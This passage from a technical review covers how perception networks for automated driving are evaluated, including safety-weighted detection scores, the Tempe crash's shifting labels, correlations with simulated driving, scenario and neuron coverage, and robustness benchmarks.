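3. They multiply criticality by severity and combine the results into an object score. The worst case has 16 times the normal weight and the next worst four times.
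4. A lane score reflects how far ahead the network detects the lane, how far it is off to the side, and whether the error could lead the vehicle into oncoming traffic.
5. They combine the two scores so that the worse one dominates, then adjust the result. It falls, for example, if the network has badly misplaced the lane and a missed object lies inside the lane it reports.

The formula for combining the object score S₁ and the lane score S₂ is

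S = 1 − (((1 − S₁)⁵ + (1 − S₂)⁵)/2)^(1/5).

An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 give 0.39, whereas a simple average would give 0.6.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 159 scenarios with 4,995 frames from DeepAccident, a dataset designed for accident prediction. Every scenario they selected ends in a collision. The standard score in the table is F1, which combines precision and recall.

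| | Mean F1 | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.974 | 0.697 |
| Lanes | 0.869 | 0.542 |
| Objects and lanes together | not calculated | 0.552 |

The combined safety score ranges from 0.012 to 0.985. The gap between 0.974 and 0.552 is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores are on different scales and the lower one also includes lane errors. One scene is more convincing, in which the vehicle does not detect a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

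The errors in this test came from statistical models of sensors, not real perception networks. The test therefore shows that the score is sensitive to dangerous misses, as its designers intended, but not that a network with a better score would crash less often.

### The Tempe crash and changing labels

All these metrics focus on objects that the network misses, falsely detects or puts in the wrong place. A network can detect a person and still give the planner wrong information about what that person will do.

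In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, which Volk and colleagues quote, the software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, with "varying expectations of future travel path".

The label matters because the planner uses it to predict how an object will move. It might predict that an unknown object will stay where it is, and that a vehicle or bicycle will continue along its lane. Neither prediction fits a person walking across the road. If the label keeps changing, the system may replace one wrong prediction with another while the person comes closer. The changing labels may not have been the only cause of the crash, but they gave the system an unstable basis for deciding whether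 to brake.

Per-frame scores can hide this problem. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 50 frames, and the network draws an accurate box around her in each one but switches between wrong labels. If the test ignores classes, recall is 100%. If it takes them into account, the result is 50 missed pedestrians and 50 false objects of other classes, the same as if the network had labeled her a bicycle in every frame. Neither result shows that the label changed. The severity table in the RICC paper does not help much either, because it lists mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle as a fairly mild error.

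Volk and colleagues conclude that metrics should give more weight to change over time and to consistent classification. Their own score includes tracking errors and detection delays but has no separate term for label changes. Gamerdinger and colleagues removed the tracking part from the later metric because tracking results correlate strongly with detection results. That correlation may hold on average, but removing tracking makes the score less suited to detecting a failure like the one in Tempe. A more direct check would count how often each tracked object's label changes, or compare the object's predicted path with its actual path.

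### Dependence on the planner and the weights

A common objection to consequence-based metrics is that their results depend on choices unrelated to the perception network. Li and Yang demonstrate this with their own metric. A vehicle travels at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and its detector misses a stationary obstacle ahead. With a planner that limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, the vehicle needs about 30 metres to stop, compared with about 20 metres if the planner allows up to 6 m/s².

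For the vehicle with gentler braking, the worst place to miss the obstacle is 30 metres ahead. At 20 or 25 metres, it would hit the obstacle even after detecting it, so a miss makes less difference. The vehicle that brakes harder could still stop from those distances, so the same miss takes away its chance to avoid the crash. A supplier that sells one network to two carmakers could therefore receive two different scores for it. A carmaker could also make a late detection look less harmful by fitting weaker brakes.

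Li and Yang reply that dependence on the planner is not necessarily a drawback. They advise developers to verify the planner thoroughly before using it for evaluation, and to compare scores only when they come from the same planner. This is a good answer for a manufacturer choosing a network for a particular vehicle, because the harm from a miss depends on how that vehicle drives. It is less helpful for a public ranking of detectors or for a supplier that does not know which planner its customer will use.

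Kaul and colleagues avoid the planner by calculating how hard the vehicle would have to brake. For a missed stationary object, the required deceleration is

a = v²/(2(R − v × t)),

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. At 10 m/s, an object 30 metres away requires 1.9 m/s², which is gentle braking. At 12 metres it requires 5.6 m/s². The score for a missed object is the highest deceleration needed while the network was missing it. For a false object, they estimate how much speed the vehicle would lose by braking for it. In one recording, a false object stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, at a cost of 26 km/h.

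On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. If those thresholds are reasonable, most of the errors counted in a standard score hardly matter. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding errors worth investigating, not as a replacement for tests in which the vehicle drives.

This approach doesn't need a planner, but it still depends on assumptions such as the reaction time and the thresholds. The verbal labels for safety scores are also a matter of choice. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while Gamerdinger and colleagues call the same range "bad", although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries. Developers can at least test whether their conclusion holds under different assumptions. Among the three networks in the earlier example, B remains the worst if the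 weight for overlooking a pedestrian rises from 4 to 100, but A and C swap ranks.

### Detection scores and simulated driving

Most evidence for consequence-based metrics consists of chosen examples and human opinions. A stronger test is to have a vehicle drive using a detector's output in closed loop, where the vehicle's actions affect what it encounters next. A simulator makes this possible without endangering anyone.

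In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to test how well a range of detection metrics predicts driving performance. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved a version of each after 36 and 72 hours of training. They tested each of the 16 resulting detectors on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural planner called PlanT chose the path. The simulator gave the vehicle its lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the detector only had to find other road users.

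The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the results, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The last two rows show planner-centric metrics, which compare the plan the planner makes from detections with the plan it makes from ground truth.

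| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the end points of the two plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Average precision predicted collisions surprisingly well, even though it ignores the consequences of detection errors. It did better still when Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, reaching a correlation of 0.955. The planner-centric metrics they tested did worse, although these metrics used the same planner that drove the vehicle. One possible reason is that they average over every frame of a route, so a few dangerous seconds have little effect on the score. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or the metric by Li and Yang, so their results don't show that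 every planner-centric metric would do badly.

These correlations are probably higher than a manufacturer should expect. Half of the detectors had received only half of their training, which widens the range of quality, and telling weak detectors from strong ones is easier than ranking several strong ones. Each detector's metrics also came from the frames it encountered on its own test drives, not from a separate set of recordings. With 16 detectors, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the order of the metrics is also uncertain. Schreier and colleagues warn that another planner might react to different errors. They recommend offline scores for rough comparisons, since calculating them takes about four minutes and testing one detector in the simulator takes three days.

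*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for a safety-oriented metric. The metric checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the vehicle, and whether it places the object too far away. Suppose the rear of a truck is 20 metres ahead. A box that begins at 22 metres and one that begins at 18 can have the same IoU, but the first makes the gap look larger than it is, so it gets a distance score of about 0.91 while the second gets 1. Liao and colleagues average the safety metric with NDS, partly because the safety metric alone does not cover missed and false objects.

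In closed-loop simulation, the combined metric had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mAP. These figures are encouraging, but they come from an earlier study by the group that designed the metric, and the table that reproduces them omits the planner and the number of detectors. The mAP figure is also well below the 0.903 that Schreier and colleagues found for collisions, which suggests that the strength of the relationship depends on the set-up.

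Simulated collisions can also be too rare to show which of two good systems is safer. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which parts of a camera image the YOLOv8s detector should examine. In the simulation, a program steers along the route without reacting to other road users, and a controller brakes in response to the objects that perception reports. Each method completed 465 drives, covering three random variations of each of 155 routes. The proposed method had two preventable collisions, and the alternatives had between five and eight. Even the largest gap, two against eight, would arise by chance about one time in nine if both methods were equally good. The paper describes the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not driving safety.

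### Networks that drive directly from sensor data

Detection scores require a list of detected objects. An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Early versions often produced nothing else. More recent ones, such as UniAD and SparseDrive, also produce detected objects and a map, and developers train all the parts together.

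If an end-to-end network outputs a list of objects, engineers can still calculate recall or a consequence-based score, and improving perception may make the driving safer. Liao and colleagues trained SparseDrive with more weight on errors on the near side of an object, and report that its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. But a good object list is weaker evidence of safe driving for such a network than for a conventional chain of modules, because the planner may use internal signals that are missing from the list. The vehicle could therefore brake for a pedestrian who is not on the list or ignore one who is.

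If there is no object list, engineers have to score the planned path. A traditional measure is its average distance from the path a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with closed-loop results for seven driving networks and found no significant correlation. It also describes earlier work in which a simple network matched the best scores on nuScenes using only the vehicle's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic.

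Newer benchmarks score a path by its consequences. NAVSIM scores a planned four-second path on avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area, progress and comfort, while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording. Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for eight networks tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The networks ranked similarly by total NAVSIM score and by Bench2Drive driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The collision part of the NAVSIM score correlated less closely with the driving score (0.45) than the progress part did (0.83).

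All eight networks scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. This result therefore does not mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant. The driving score is also a poor measure of safety. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score for a route, so a vehicle that hits one and finishes gets 50 points out of 100, more than the 40 given to a vehicle that drives faultlessly but gets stuck after 40% of the route.

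The SafeDrive network had the best collision score but ranked fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because they also write that the test protocol used for these results reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

*iPad* (2025) tested 20 training stages of each of two versions of its driving network, also called iPad, and reports that better collision scores against recorded traffic went with worse driving in Bench2Drive. The paper suggests that this happens because recorded traffic does not react to the vehicle. If the vehicle slows down, for example, a recorded car behind it keeps its original speed and may drive into it, although a real driver would have braked.

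Failures are also harder to explain without an object list. When a conventional system fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether she was on the list to decide whether to examine the detector or the planner. If a network outputs only a path, they cannot tell from the output whether it failed to detect her or predicted that she would stop at the kerb.

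## Completeness: does covering more situations find more failures?

Every measure of correctness, from recall to a count of simulated collisions, describes only the situations in the test. A network that finds every pedestrian on 1,000 dry roads may miss one on a wet road. Developers therefore also measure completeness. One approach is to list the conditions in which the vehicle will drive and count how many combinations of them the data contain. Another is to count how many of the network's internal states the data produce.

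Both approaches borrow from ordinary software testing the assumption that tests that cover more find more faults. The evidence is mostly against this assumption for internal states. For listed conditions, the answer depends largely on whether failures come from one or two conditions at a time or from rarer combinations.

### Pairs of conditions

Cheng and colleagues explain scenario coverage with three operating conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and road shape (straight or curvy). These give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 full combinations. A realistic list of conditions produces an unmanageable number of combinations, so the metric instead counts pairs of values from different conditions. In this example there are nine pairs of weather and surface, six of weather and road shape, and six of surface and road shape, for a total of 21.

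Suppose a dataset contains two images, each labelled for all three conditions. The first shows a straight stone road in sunshine. It covers three pairs: sunny with stone, sunny with straight, and stone with straight. The second shows a curvy tarmac road in rain and covers three others, so the score is 6/21, or 29%. A third image of a curvy mud road under clouds adds three more pairs and raises the score to 9/21, or 43%. (One fraction in the paper has a denominator of 14, which is a misprint.)

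The group's software, nn-dependability-kit, applies the same count to photographs of the A9 motorway near Munich. Cheng and colleagues describe each photograph by its weather (three values), day or night, inner or outer lane, road shape (straight, left bend or right bend) and dry or wet surface. Six photographs cover 6 of the 72 full combinations (8%) but 32 of the 57 pairs (56%). The software suggests adding an image of a cloudy night in the inner lane, on a dry right-hand bend, which would cover seven more pairs and raise the score to 68%. Developers can exclude pairs that cannot occur, such as sunshine at night.

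Aiming to cover more situations is a sensible way to plan data collection. Cheng and colleagues contrast it with driving as many kilometres as possible, which may record the same few scenarios repeatedly.

A small number of images can achieve 100% pairwise coverage. If all 57 pairs were possible, nine well-chosen images would cover them. Nine suitable images would also cover every pair with 40 yes-or-no conditions, which have about a trillion full combinations. Passing a test with nine images is not enough reason to trust a network, so full pairwise coverage is at best a minimum.

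A dataset that covers every pair of conditions can still miss combinations of three or more. The A9 example has 134 possible combinations of three values, and nine images can contain at most 90 of them. Suppose a network fails only on wet left-hand bends at night. The data may include wet roads at night, wet left-hand bends, and left-hand bends at night in separate images, but no image with all three conditions.

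Each pair also needs only one image to count as covered. A single photograph of a wet road at night cannot show whether the network finds 60% or 99% of pedestrians in those conditions. None of the five A9 conditions concerns other road users, so the photograph need not contain a pedestrian. Drizzle and a cloudburst both count as "rainy". The score gives a pair that drivers meet every day the same weight as one they meet once in ten years.

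### States of the network

People write the lists of conditions, but a network may group situations differently. It might treat a wet road in low sun much like a snowy one. Cheng and colleagues therefore also count combinations of "on" and "off" neurons inside the network. They consider a neuron on when its output is positive, which they take as a sign that it has detected some feature. In the layers near the output, where neurons respond to larger and more meaningful features, each combination acts as a scenario that nobody had to define.

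Their neuron k-activation metric looks at groups of k neurons in one layer. Each group has 2ᵏ on-off states, so a layer of c neurons has

C(c, k) × 2ᵏ

cells to fill, where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of c. A layer of 256 neurons contains 32,640 pairs with four states each, hence the earlier figure of 130,560 for k = 2. For k = 3 there are about 22 million. The score is the share of cells that at least one image fills.

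The score is hard to interpret for two reasons. Any image puts every pair of neurons into exactly one of its four states, so the first image always scores 25%. A score of 100% may also be impossible, because two neurons that respond to the same feature may never be in opposite states. Developers usually don't know which states can't occur, so a score of 70% could mean that the test images are too similar or that they have covered nearly everything the network can do.

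For k = 1, the metric is close to neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* introduced in 2017. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The version by Cheng and colleagues also checks that each neuron is off at least once. *DeepXplore* reports that the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, together reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage on three networks. The same images can therefore give different coverage on networks that perform the same task.

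Cheng and colleagues themselves point out that whether a single neuron is active usually has little connection with the output of the whole network. Counting pairs of neurons instead gives a finer measure, but it is not obviously more closely related to the output.

Their activation pattern metric uses the same on-off states, but instead measures how many images switch on an unusual number of neurons. It assumes that images of one scenario should switch on a similar number. Suppose a developer takes 200 images of rain at night and a layer of 256 neurons, and sorts the images into eight groups by how many neurons are on (up to 32, 33 to 64, and so on). The largest group has 120 images, with 97 to 128 neurons on. The two neighbouring groups hold another 50. The remaining 30 images are far from the usual number, so the metric is 30/200, or 15%. The developer then examines these 30 to find out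 what sets them apart.

*NCCR* (2025) offers some support for the premise. On 1,000 MNIST images, digits of the same class produced very similar outputs on the same neurons in three small networks. However, handwritten 7s vary much less than road scenes on a rainy night, so the result may not carry over to automotive perception. The metric also counts active neurons regardless of which ones they are, so it can't distinguish between two images that activate entirely different sets of 100 neurons.

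The same result is a problem for neuron coverage, because if each class has its own typical level of activation, coverage depends partly on which classes are in the test. *NCCR* concludes that blindly trying to raise coverage is unreasonable.

### Does neuron coverage find failures?

In early studies, researchers added adversarial images to a test set and saw coverage rise, which suggested that tests with higher coverage find more errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) proposed another explanation. The tools in those studies searched for adversarial images, so they would have found errors whether or not coverage was related to errors.

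The best-known test came a year later, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues took two standard methods for making adversarial images and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. They used six networks that classify digits or small photographs and two that predict a steering angle from a car's camera.

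They then checked whether test sets with higher coverage fooled the network with more images, had images that looked more natural, and spread the network's answers more evenly over the classes.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

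So raising coverage on purpose usually failed to help and often did harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless. They warn against using it as a target, which is different from only measuring the coverage of an existing set of road images. Coverage also depends a good deal on the threshold. In their example with six neurons, the same activations give a coverage of 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

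*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar result for retraining. Researchers generated images with a coverage-driven tool and retrained networks on them. Coverage rose, but the networks' measured quality did not. The tool was also less effective than an ordinary adversarial method that ignored coverage.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) concludes that current coverage metrics often correlate only weakly with error detection. They are also worse at choosing which images to test first than simpler methods, such as picking images on which the network is uncertain. The survey finds no consensus on how to evaluate a coverage metric. It lists 16 studies of how a metric's settings affect the results, but only five that calculate the correlation between coverage and error detection. The studies also use a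 narrow range of test data. MNIST appears in 64 studies and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in 48, while the Udacity driving data appear in nine.

The study that separates novelty from error most carefully is *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which looks at language models. It started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered copies of each. Both copies had small changes, such as a misspelt word, but the model still answered one correctly and got the other wrong. If coverage detects errors, adding the copies the model got wrong should raise it much more than adding the harmless ones.

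The table shows results for two of the seven metrics tested. Boundary coverage counts neurons whose output leaves the range seen in training, so it could plausibly detect problems.

| Type of language model | Neuron coverage: harmless changes | Neuron coverage: wrong answers | Boundary coverage: harmless changes | Boundary coverage: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only, such as Llama 2 | +0.019 | +0.041 | +0.216 | +0.221 |
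| Encoder only, such as BERT | +0.024 | +0.026 | +0.193 | +0.198 |
| Both, such as T5 | +0.028 | +0.030 | +0.208 | +0.199 |

Boundary coverage jumps by about 0.2 in every case, almost entirely because the texts are new. Averaged over all metrics and models, wrong answers added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless changes. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, so coverage contains some information about errors, but far too little to be useful. Using coverage to guide the search for failures found slightly more of them, a gain the paper gives as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

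The study tested language models, and camera images differ from text in ways that could limit how well its findings apply to perception networks. But the findings agree with the earlier image research, and the study's design made it possible to answer a question that the early studies left open.

### What coverage might be good for

Defenders of coverage reasonably reply that these studies measure it against the wrong standard. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug has low coverage, while a thorough set of tests has high coverage even if they all pass. A set of adversarial images is like the single test, so its failure to raise coverage is weak evidence about whether broad testing is worthwhile.

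Kim and colleagues also object to the choice of faults. Most studies count only adversarial images as faults, although networks also fail on ordinary images, and developers make mistakes in training code and settings. They recommend testing coverage metrics against real faults or deliberately inserted ones.

A small demonstration used 101 damaged versions of a network that classifies photographs. The normal test images exposed 44 of them. A second set, made of slightly altered images that did not change the original network's answers, exposed 46, although earlier researchers had assumed that such a set must be weaker. The difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but the result does show that the assumption was unsafe.

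Kim and colleagues defend only some metrics. They mainly criticize neural coverage, a 2023 proposal that measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score can fall even though more has been tested. The inventors tried to fix this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the images. In one trial, shuffling them changed the score by 10%. Both table-based counts from 2018 avoid these defects, because new images can never lower them and the order doesn't matter. Their maximum is also fixed, though it may be unreachable.

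The reply is right about what coverage means, but if high coverage need not go with finding failures, a developer who cites it in a safety argument needs another reason to care about it. The best candidate is that coverage can indicate how varied the test set is. Ren and colleagues found that coverage reflected the variety of the texts in 26 of 33 cases and the balance of classes in 30 of 33. A low score can therefore reveal a repetitive test set. For road images, though, developers can often see repetition more easily from the labels for weather, lighting and road type.

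None of these three experiments tested the pair-counting version by Cheng and colleagues on an object detector, and it might do better than single-neuron coverage. Anyone who wants to rely on it should show that it does. The retina project is not encouraging, because a falling score there looked like a good sign.

### From covered combinations to new ones

The important question for scenario coverage is whether good results on the covered combinations predict good results on the others. Herd and Burton cut the trusted recall for construction signs to 70% when the data covered 90% of the combinations, but they chose this rule rather than deriving it from measurements.

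Kim and colleagues write that a related metric, input domain coverage, correlates strongly with fault detection, though they give no figure. This metric uses a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers and then counts combinations of those numbers, much as scenario coverage counts combinations of weather and road surface. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes a method that also generates new images for the missing combinations, but it cautions that these images may be unrealistic.

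A test that finds more faults does not necessarily predict performance in new conditions. A direct check would withhold some combinations of conditions, such as all wet bends at night, and compare the network's results there with a prediction from the rest. The prediction can succeed only if conditions combine in a fairly simple way. Werling and colleagues rely on sparsity of effects, the statistical principle that in most systems a few factors and a few interactions between them account for most of the variation. If this holds for a detector, the results from testing all pairs of conditions can be used to predict much of its performance on untested triples.

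Their example shows what goes wrong when tests leave out the pairs. A team wants to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. It suspects four factors and picks a low and a high value for each:

- how far the obstacle sticks out to the side (0.5 or 1.5 m)
- the angle at which it stands (0° or 30°)
- the speed of the automated vehicle (8 or 17 m/s)
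- rain (none or 3 mm an hour)

The team first tests the combination in which every factor is low, then raises each factor alone. After that, it tries a factorial design, which tests every combination.

| | One factor at a time | Factorial design |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 5 | 16 |
| Repeats of each | 20 | 6 |
| Total trials | 100 | 96 |
| Pairs of values covered | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
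| Influences found | Offset, speed | Offset, speed, angle, and angle combined with speed |

The first design misses the angle because the angle has no effect at low speed, and the team changes it only at low speed. In the formula behind the example, raising the speed alone increases the result by 10 units, and turning the obstacle alone changes nothing. Adding these effects gives an expected increase of 10 when both change, but the true increase is 2. Repeating the same five combinations would not have helped, since none has a turned obstacle at high speed.

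A pairwise coverage score would have revealed this gap before anyone drove, because "turned" with "fast" is one of the six missing pairs. A different set of five combinations would cover all 24 pairs, but with so few the team could not tell whether a poor result came from the angle, the speed or both together. The factorial design can separate them because it includes every combination in equal numbers. Its margins of error are also about a third narrower, because all 96 trials contribute to the estimate for each factor, compared with 40 of the 100 in the first design.

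Werling and colleagues simulated these data from a formula they had chosen, plus random noise. That let them check that the factorial design gave the right answer, but it means the example contains no information about real sensors. In the formula, rain has no effect, and a higher speed lengthens the detection distance, the opposite of what the team in the example expected. The data also follow the sparsity principle because the formula has only one interaction, so they can't show that real detectors are as simple.

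With ten factors, a full factorial design needs 1,024 combinations, so engineers usually test a selected fraction and assume that complicated interactions are negligible. These tests would miss a failure that needs four conditions at once. Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak factor in the model if it affects several sensors at once, because it could defeat the redundancy between them.

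### Conditions that nobody listed

The factorial design revealed the effect of the angle only because someone had included the angle among the factors to test. Werling and colleagues start with suggestions from experts, and scenario coverage starts with a table of conditions, so neither method can reveal a condition that was left out.

The score does not show the omission either. Suppose a dataset covers all 57 pairs in the A9 example, and then a tester discovers that the network fails when the sun is low. The developers add whether the sun is low to the list and find that no image shows a low sun. The data now cover 69 of 81 pairs, so the score drops from 100% to 85%, even though the images and the network have not changed.

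Counting states inside the network and compressing images into numbers were both meant to avoid this dependence on a list, but a network can only distinguish situations by features it has learned. If it has never learned to tell an electric scooter from a pedestrian, a test set full of scooters may fill no new coverage cells.

Developers therefore also need to look for conditions on the road that they did not anticipate. ISO 21448 calls for monitoring after release and using new findings in development. This helps with conditions that occur often enough for someone to notice, but, as Werling and colleagues acknowledge, no improvement guarantees that a perception system will cope with every new combination of conditions.

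Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how much remains unseen without knowing what it is. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. The method relies on the things observed exactly once. New kinds of event are probably rare if almost every kind in a log has occurred many times, but more probably remain unseen if many kinds have occurred only once.

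Suppose a test fleet logs 2,000 unusual events, and engineers sort them into 140 kinds. Thirty kinds have occurred once and 15 have occurred twice. The estimated probability that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of events:

30 / 2,000 = 1.5%.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a cautious estimate of how many kinds are still missing. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number of kinds seen twice. Here that gives 30² / (2 × 15) = 30, so there are probably at least 30 kinds of unusual event that the fleet has not yet encountered.

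Developers could use such figures to decide whether to continue collecting data, which they cannot do with a coverage score of 100%. The figures depend on how finely the engineers sort the events. One engineer might put mattresses, ladders and dead deer in a single category, "object on the road", while another counts each separately. The events also have to be independent, so fifty vehicles caught in the same hailstorm count as one event. The estimate applies only to the roads and seasons in which the fleet drove, and it gives harmless and deadly oddities equal weight.

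The log is the weakest point in the estimate of what is missing. A vehicle usually records an event because a driver intervened, two sensors gave conflicting readings or the network's confidence was low. If the network misses a person at the roadside but its confidence is high and nothing happens, the vehicle doesn't record the event, and the estimate comes out too low.

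## Robustness: do results on disturbed images carry over to the road?

Developers who lack photographs of fog can add artificial haze to existing ones, as in the stop-sign case. This is much cheaper than waiting for bad weather, and the existing boxes still fit because the haze does not move the objects. The results are useful only if a network that performs well in artificial haze also performs well in real fog.

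Artificial disturbances are good at exposing a fragile network but less reliable for choosing between networks or setting a pass mark. In one widely used benchmark, a training method raised the score by 41% on disturbed images but by only 1% to 5% on real images of rain, snow and night.

### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" for three properties, and each has its own measure.

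| Robustness to | Usual measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disturbance, such as fog, dirt or sensor noise | Share of the normal detection score that remains on disturbed images | Covers only the disturbances somebody chose to test |
| Deliberate manipulation | Share of images on which an attack succeeds, for a fixed maximum change | A stronger attack may succeed where this one failed |
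| Every input within a mathematical bound | Share of images for which a proof succeeds | Holds only for those images and for changes within the bound |

A network can do well on the first measure and badly on the second because an attacker, unlike weather, searches for its weaknesses. For example, a neuron might add up 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel randomly becomes one brightness level (out of 255) lighter or darker, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.012. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can shift the sum by 3.9, about 300 times as much, and the image still looks the same to a person. Pavlitska and colleagues note that this weakness may be intrinsic to networks with so many inputs and not just a result of poor training.

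### How much confidence a disturbance costs

The robustness metric in the RICC paper, adversarial confidence loss, mixes natural disturbance and deliberate manipulation. Developers choose a list of disturbances, which can range from a simple rotation to an attack, and limit the strength of each. They apply every disturbance to every test image, note the largest fall in confidence for each image, and average these falls:

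loss = (1/N) × Σ max [c(x) − c(Tᵢ(x))],

where N is the number of images, c(x) the network's confidence on the original image x, and c(Tᵢ(x)) its confidence after disturbance i. Cheng and colleagues write the formula with the opposite sign, so their losses are negative.

In the paper's example, the network classifies a photograph as a car with a confidence of 0.91. The most harmful of three disturbances is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. It lowers the confidence to 0.69, so this image contributes a confidence loss of 0.22. With a cut-off of 0.5, the car would still be on the object list.

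Cheng and colleagues report a larger loss in their paper on nn-dependability-kit, where they call the same metric perturbation loss. They applied seven disturbances to a photograph of a German sign that marks the end of a no-overtaking zone. Random noise cut the network's confidence from 100% to 16.6%, and the network classified the image as a different sign. Over the whole dataset, haze and fog reduced confidence by almost nothing even on the worst image, while snow and FGSM reduced it a lot, so a single score for "weather" would have hidden the difference between fog and snow.

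Averaging over images can hide a rare large loss in the same way. Suppose three networks each detect 1,000 pedestrians with a confidence of 0.90, and the system discards boxes with a confidence below 0.5.

| Network | Loss on each image | Average loss | Largest loss | Pedestrians lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 on 990 images, 0.80 on 10 | 0.018 | 0.80 | 10 |
| B | 0.05 on all 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0 |
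| C | 0.01 on 999 images, 0.85 on 1 | 0.011 | 0.85 | 1 |

Network B has the worst average but is the only network that loses no pedestrians. The software also reports the largest loss, which correctly ranks B first but puts A ahead of C, even though A loses ten times as many pedestrians as C. Developers can avoid both problems by using the same test runs to count the objects that drop below the cut-off.

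Scores from different lists of disturbances are not comparable. The formula uses only the largest drop in confidence for each image, so adding disturbances to the list can never improve the score, and a developer may improve it considerably by removing snow. The metric also measures only confidence in the correct answer, so it does not count false detections, such as a pedestrian that the network detects in the noise.

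### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark fixes a list of disturbances so that everyone tests against the same ones. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues built an early one for object detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). They took 15 disturbances from an earlier benchmark for image classification, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. They applied each at five levels of severity to three public datasets, including Cityscapes, which contains street scenes.

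The main score, mean performance under corruption (mPC), is the mean of the average precision over all 75 combinations of disturbance and severity. Dividing it by the score on undisturbed images gives the relative performance (rPC). A standard detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 36.4% on the original Cityscapes images and 12.2% on the disturbed ones, so it kept about a third of its performance. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of simpler everyday photographs, it kept 60%.

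The relative score can be higher for a worse detector. Michaelis and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN on street scenes repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes texture less reliable and so encourages the network to use shape. When trained only on repainted images, the network kept 51.5% of its detection score when the test images were disturbed. When trained on both original and repainted images, it kept 47.4%, but it scored higher on both undisturbed and disturbed images. Michaelis and colleagues therefore rank detectors by mPC and report the relative score as a supplement.

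They also found that the size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of its effect. Impulse noise cut performance drastically although it changes only a few pixels, while fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves the outlines of objects in place. Across the disturbances on PASCAL VOC, detectors tended to lose slightly less performance where the average pixel change was larger.

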